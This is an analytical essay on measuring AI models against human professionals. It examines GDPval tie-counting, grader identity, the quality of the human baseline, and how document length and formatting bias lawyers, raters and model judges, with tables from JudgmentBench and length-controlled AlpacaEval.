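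Most win rates so far have counted a tie as half a win for each side. GDPval's scores count a tie as a full win for the model, so 50% no longer means that the two sides are equal. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model as good as the professionals would score 55%, and a model that scored 50% would have won 40% of its comparisons and lost 50%. Yet OpenAI's chart marks the human baseline at 50%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. TechRadar also describes the original study's scores as how often the AI did better than a professional.

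Patwardhan and colleagues separate wins from ties only in a chart. In their cost analysis, they also list "win rates", defined as how often graders rated the model's work better than the human's. These are 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o. The table above gives combined scores for wins and ties for three of these four models, and all three win rates are slightly higher than those scores. Wins alone can't exceed wins plus ties, so the win rates evidently include ties.

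Even the best model in the original study lost to professionals more than half the time, so professionals came out ahead however many ties there were. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of the time, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up about 70% of comparisons, which is hard to believe. The size of its lead is less certain. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate would be 80% if 10% of comparisons were ties and 70% if 30% were.

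### Who graded the 2026 results

OpenAI didn't say in its GPT-5.5 announcement whether people or a model did the grading. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described the GPT-5.4 result as the verdict of independent experts. This account is second-hand and doesn't cover GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two human graders. But it did worse when grading OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own answers more highly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human grading.

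In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a different measure, GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models against one another on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. By the standard Elo formula, that 254-point gap means Sol would win about 81% of direct comparisons. The ranking includes no professionals, so it can't show how much the lead over human work has grown.

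### How good was the human work?

The professionals had the right skills, and the people who judged their work knew the job, but the professionals' incentives were more ordinary. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour and occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work that passed its quality checks. Their pay did not depend on beating a model. A consultant whose client will read the report, or an engineer whose drawing will go to a factory, has more reason to spend another hour on the work.

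The professionals also had an advantage, because they had written the requests and knew the work behind them. A model had one attempt and couldn't ask what the client wanted. The reviews should have limited this advantage, and graders considered 89% of the requests well specified and 8% underspecified.

But a complete request also helps the model, since somebody has already worked out what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting requests to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers mention no new human deliverables for this test, so the professionals' work was presumably still based on the full instructions. Professionals given the same short requests might have done worse too, or might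 have asked a colleague.

Models also did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer. Longer tasks may be harder for models, or the professionals may have put more effort into them. As with OpenAI's book summaries, the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns faults in the human work. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' complaints about four models but gave no breakdown for the professionals. They also acknowledge that their cost analysis ignores the possibility that the human deliverable was unsatisfactory. So we can't tell how often GPT-5.5 won or tied, as it did 84.9% of the time, because its work was excellent and how often because the professional had made a mistake.

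*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, with human experts on the same 220 tasks, first using deliverables from experts working alone and then using a stronger reference, deliverables from experts who had used Claude. Only the human deliverables changed between the two comparisons. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The paper's scores for each group of occupations imply that GLM 5.2 won or tied about 58% of the time against unassisted experts, so its score against assisted experts would be around 29%.

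That is a large effect, but the judge was a model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts in 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. Different people produced the two sets of references, so some of the difference may come from their individual skill. The judge may also have scored the assisted work higher because of Claude's style. Even so, professionals working with AI are now a harder human standard to beat than professionals working without it, and a more realistic one for many jobs.

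### Length, and how a document looks

Patwardhan and colleagues report no word, page or slide counts for the models' or the professionals' documents, and no adjustment for length. We therefore don't know whether the models' documents were longer or whether graders rewarded length, as lawyers did in another 2026 comparison.

Presentation raises much the same problem as length. A grader notices a clean layout before reading anything and may take it as a sign of careful work, but a clean layout can also make a slide easier to follow.

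The scores differ sharply by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder (2025). GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. One would expect this pattern if attractive formatting won votes. But the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations and required different work, so they may have suited the models less.

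Comparing models on the same tasks avoids that difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-5 overall, although GPT-5 did better on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues credit Claude with better layout and visual design, and GPT-5 with following instructions more closely. They also used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure. The table groups these types and shows each group as a percentage of all the graded model's deliverables.

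| Type of failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing content or wrong kind of file | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

The first version of the paper says GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. These figures, from the later version, show that it failed to follow instructions more often than it made formatting errors. Its formatting failure rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than Claude's, which is about a quarter of the gap between their overall scores.

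The table probably understates the effect of appearance, because it records only what graders found wrong, not what they liked. The listed failures together occur in 18% of GPT-5's deliverables, but GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons. In many of the other losses, the grader may have found nothing wrong with GPT-5's version and preferred the human one because it was more useful or just looked better.

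OpenAI tried to improve the appearance of GPT-5's work. Over half of the model's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. OpenAI then prompted it to turn each page into an image, inspect the result and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

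Those five points don't measure the effect of appearance alone, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work against the request and to avoid unnecessary words. The researchers also gave it access to web pages and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. Selection alone can raise a win rate considerably, as it did for WebGPT. But most of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, so fixing all of them might have produced a larger gain.

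Newer models produce better-looking documents. The Decoder reports that evaluators preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, citing their looks and visual variety. GPT-5.4 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that increase came from better design and how much from better analysis.

*Better Deck or Different Judge* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) compared how model judges scored presentations for investment banks with and without the design visible. The system it tested combines a fairly small language model with financial calculations, templates and automatic checks. When the judges could see the slides, they scored the system's decks 8.5 to 16.9 points out of 100 above decks that the same language model wrote from a short prompt. When five of the judges saw only the text, without page numbers, standard headings and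 other traces of the template, the system's lead was 20.4 to 33.6 points out of 95.

Its lead therefore didn't depend on attractive slides. The increase may mean little, because the judges compared versions side by side in the text-only round but had graded them in separate sessions before. The texts still differed in length and structure, and the experiment involved no human graders or human-written decks. An equivalent test for GDPval would put the professional's and the model's content into the same plain template and ask the same kind of professionals to choose again.

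## Legal documents with the length difference reversed (2026)

Nobody has shown whether GDPval's graders favoured longer documents, but *JudgmentBench* tested practising lawyers for that preference. The same language model wrote both documents in every pair, so the results are about how length affects expert raters and can't show how models compare with human writers.

For each pair, the researchers had asked the model to write one document better than the other. The lawyers usually chose that document, but it was also the longer one in almost every pair. When the researchers reversed the length difference, making that document the shorter one, the lawyers chose it less than half the time.

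### When the better document is always longer

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it, and another is to write a list of questions for prospective jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each document at each of three levels: intermediate, good and excellent. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. Every prompt included an instruction to be concise and avoid padding.

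Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared 1,530 pairs of documents and had to choose one from each pair. They preferred the higher-level document 66.9% of the time.

Depth and completeness add length, and on a typical task the excellent documents were twice as long as the intermediate ones and 1.38 times as long as the good ones. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the 66.9% could reflect a preference for quality, length, or both.

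The researchers checked in two ways whether the levels differed in quality. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4, which was instructed not to reward verbosity by itself, preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. It may have rewarded length anyway, but the higher-level document was almost always longer, so it's impossible to tell from its choices.

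The lawyers probably didn't read everything closely. Half of the comparisons took less than two minutes. Judging by the typical differences in length, the three documents for one task had about 4,500 words in total, so a lawyer who spent two minutes on each of the three comparisons would have had to read 750 words a minute to finish them. A lawyer who skims has more reason to treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

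### Making the weaker document longer

To separate length from quality, the researchers kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker document paired with it. Claude used the same prompt as before, with a target word count added. If the excellent document had E words and the original weaker one had B, the target was 2E − B. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target would be 3,000, making the new version 1,000 words longer than the excellent document instead of 1,000 words shorter.

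Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs that they had judged before, now with the longer rivals.

| Excellent document compared with | Pairs | Win rate at original lengths | Win rate after reversal | Estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 57.0% |

When the weaker documents were the longer ones, they won 56.3% of the time. Their extra length, and whatever came with it, outweighed the higher quality requested for the excellent documents.

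The estimates in the last column come from a simple model. Let L be the part of the excellent document's lead that goes with length, and Q the part that comes from everything else. If the reversal changes only the sign of L, then

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2L = 0.703 − 0.437, so L is 13.3 percentage points. Adding them shows that Q is 7.0 points. At equal lengths, L is zero and the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time. Length therefore accounts for 66% of the original 20.3-point lead. The same calculation in log-odds gives 65%.

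These figures are uncertain because they depend on only 12 lawyers. The 95% confidence intervals run from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so length could account for 44% to 94% of the lead. The intervals don't allow for the possibility that a few tasks produced much of the effect.

The model also assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, but the experiment measures only the total change of 26.7 points. If a third of that change came from losing the advantage of being longer and two thirds from the disadvantage of being shorter, Q would be 11.4 points and the win rate at equal lengths would be about 61%.

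A more serious problem is that Claude wrote the new rivals afresh rather than just lengthening the old ones. It had room for more analysis, and the researchers caution that the added length may carry useful substance. Suppose the rewriting reduced the excellent documents' lead in quality by 10 points. L would then be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, and would explain about two fifths of the original lead instead of two thirds. If Claude instead padded the rivals to reach the target length, they may have become worse, and the true L would be larger than 13.3.

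The researchers could have checked this by also regenerating the weaker documents at their original lengths. Any change in the lawyers' choices would then have come from the rewriting or from judging a second time, not from length.

### Large and small differences in length

In the original comparisons, the size of the difference hardly mattered.

| Difference in words | Win rate of the higher-level document |
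|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

The win rate doesn't rise steadily down the table, as it should if every extra word improved a document's chances, and the researchers found no statistically significant relation between the size of the length difference and the win rate. They suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. Extra length may also help up to a point and then hurt, though the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

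Because of this pattern, a regression on the number of extra words, like the one OpenAI used for Reddit summaries, would have given a misleading result. It would have put the lawyers' win rate at equal length in the mid-60s, and length would have seemed to explain almost nothing. The reversal puts that rate at 57%. The two estimates cover partly different pairs, but they suggest opposite conclusions about how much length matters.

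The original data contain hardly any pairs in which the weaker document is longer, so they lack the overlap in length that such a regression needs. The researchers had to create those pairs.

### Does longer text deserve to win?

Researchers who study how school essays are marked have argued over the same question for years. In the studies they usually cite, an essay's length and its mark have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, describe two explanations. Length may be an "appropriate heuristic", since developing an argument takes a certain number of words, or its influence may be a "judgment bias".

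To test this, the researchers had 84 trainee teachers mark essays of different lengths, chosen so that professionals had marked the longer ones no higher than the shorter ones. Any remaining effect of length should be bias. Compared with the professionals, the trainees tended to undervalue length. But the professionals' marks rose with length, even after the researchers accounted for the students' English proficiency. If the professionals were too generous to long essays, a long essay was worse than a short one with the same mark, and the trainees may have been the fairer judges.

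The lawyers' choices present the same difficulty, because length could have influenced every available measure of quality. The closest to an independent measure is a set of checklists that legal experts had written for each task, which the lawyers used to score the documents on about half of their tasks. Criterion by criterion, the excellent documents earned more points than the intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons, fewer in 10.5%, and the same number in the rest.

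Although the excellent documents were twice as long, they contained little more of what the checklists rewarded. That makes a shortcut more plausible, but the checklists may also have left out qualities the lawyers liked. The researchers point out that persuasiveness and strategic judgment are hard to list in advance.

Other results from the original comparisons are mixed on whether length influenced the lawyers. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level document, which was nearly always the longer one, only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Experience may make lawyers less impressed by length, although there were only seven in the most senior group. But lawyers chose the higher-level document less often in the quicker half of the evaluations (64.9%) than in the slower half (70.8%), which is the opposite of what we would expect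 if length were mainly a shortcut for people in a hurry.

### Adding words without adding content

Another approach is to lengthen a text while trying to keep its content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. They then told GPT-4o to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and had it shorten the longer version to produce the second text in each pair. Because both texts had been rewritten, any awkwardness from rewriting was less likely to count against only one of them.

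Three people judged each pair, and the majority favoured the longer text only 33.7% of the time. Reward models scored the longer text higher 60.1% of the time. There was a similar gap in OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries, where the reward model also gave less weight to brevity than people did.

The judges often disagreed with one another. Excluding ties and fully split votes left 89 pairs. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one in six. Still, with that many pairs, a result as low as 33.7% would be unlikely if people had no preference.

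The rewriting may have changed more than length. In the researchers' example, the short text is a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. The long version adds information, recommending at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol, but its wording is also much more convoluted. People may have disliked the style of the longer texts as much as their length.

The result nevertheless shows that people don't automatically reward extra words. The lawyers may have favoured longer documents because they contained more analysis, or because padding is easier to miss when skimming thousands of words than when reading a short answer.

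A test with two kinds of pairs could help tell these explanations apart. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes one for model judges. In 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other, with no new facts. In another 25, one answer is complete and the other stops after about 40% of the text. A judge that chooses based only on length will pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that chooses based on quality will pick it only in the second. Lawyers could judge similar pairs of legal documents.

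Length may be especially persuasive when readers can't check the content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed a language model's answers to trivia and exam questions, with explanations of three different lengths, to 179 people, who estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most of the people who saw the exam questions had no expertise in the subjects, so they had little except the explanation to judge by.

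### When people ask for more

Some of the preference for longer text is deliberate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings of 29,347 chatbot replies by 1,396 people. Of the 12 features they measured, length was the most strongly related to the ratings. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the median reply had only 57 words, and at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed reply at some point, compared with 7% who asked for a shorter one.

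People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This suggests their ratings partly reflected a conscious preference, although their requests don't show that the longer replies were more accurate or useful.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of chatbot replies that people read with ratings of replies they heard. Longer replies received higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was about 40% stronger for text. Listeners can't see at a glance how long a reply is, so the effect in audio is less likely to come from appearance alone. However, the difference between the formats was barely significant, and it may exist because long replies are more tiresome to hear than to read.

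Length hardly matters in some datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined about 169,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic published from its work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The preferred replies were on average only about three words longer than the rejected ones. The lawyers' L of 13.3 points should therefore not be used to decide how much to deduct in comparisons with other raters or other kinds of text.

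### What a win rate at equal length means

Like the earlier length controls, the 57% estimate removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. The win rate should include the effect of length if, for example, a longer memo won because it included a deadline that the client would otherwise miss. Including that effect would inflate the win rate if the lawyers only took length as a sign of hard work.

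For the legal documents, the figure is 70.3% if all of L is deserved, about 64% if half of it is, and 57.0% if none of it is. It could be lower than 57%, because a busy client may be worse off with a document twice as long, whatever the lawyers think of it.

The methods for controlling length depend on different assumptions.

| Method | Where researchers used it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Reddit summaries | The equation describes the effect of length correctly, and each side is sometimes the longer one |
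| Matched lengths | News summaries of about 50 words | Writing to that length doesn't handicap one side more than the other |
| Instruction to raters | Summaries of whole books | Raters can judge how well each text uses its own length |
| Score penalty | Medical answers in HealthBench Professional | Every extra character has the same cost, and the designers know that cost |
| Reversal | Legal documents | Rewriting changes only the length, and the effect is equally strong in both directions |

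Matching lengths is the most direct choice when the task has a natural limit, as a newsletter does. Regression takes less work because it can use existing judgments. Reversing the length difference can supply the pairs that a regression lacks, but it requires documents longer than their writer would normally make them.

A score penalty reflects its designers' advance decision about how much a reader's time is worth, not an estimate of anyone's preference. The penalty may be sensible for a particular product, but it can't show why raters liked the longer answers.

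The instruction to raters is the method best suited to separating detail from padding, but it works only if raters have time to read both texts and can follow the instruction. Researchers also need an independent way to check that they did.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Regression is more reliable when it can draw on many texts of varied lengths, as in a public ranking of models. AlpacaEval is a ranking in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers, also by GPT-4 Turbo. A model could raise its score just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with the equation

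log-odds of a win = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ.

The first term is the difference in general quality between the model, m, and the baseline, b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, and the ψ values measure how much it affects each model.

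The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a large length difference counts for little more than a moderate one. A difference of one standard deviation adds 0.76φ to the log-odds, two add 0.96φ, and no difference can add more than φ. This is closer to how the lawyers behaved than a straight line would be. Dubois and colleagues estimate the result at equal lengths by setting d to zero, much as OpenAI did for Reddit summaries, and averaging the predicted win rates over all the instructions.

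They tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise and for detailed answers, then comparing each set with its standard answers. Without the correction, its win rate ranged from 22.9% for the concise answers to 64.3% for the detailed ones. With it, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers may still have scored lower because they left out useful content, or because the correction was incomplete.

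Some models moved many places in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models in their own conversations. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Two simpler methods did slightly worse. Scaling the win rate by the average difference in length gave 0.96, and averaging the separate results for longer and shorter answers gave 0.95.

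Any correction of this kind gives developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the poor results of the shortened answers to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced this to 12.2%, with almost no effect on entries that had not been manipulated.

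The closer agreement with Chatbot Arena suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more strongly than the public did, and that the correction reduced this difference. It doesn't show that the remaining preferences are all deserved, because Dubois and colleagues did not adjust the Arena votes for length, and they acknowledge that Arena users may also respond to superficial features.

Newer model judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions and conversations, an answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked 1.3 to 3 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote each answer.
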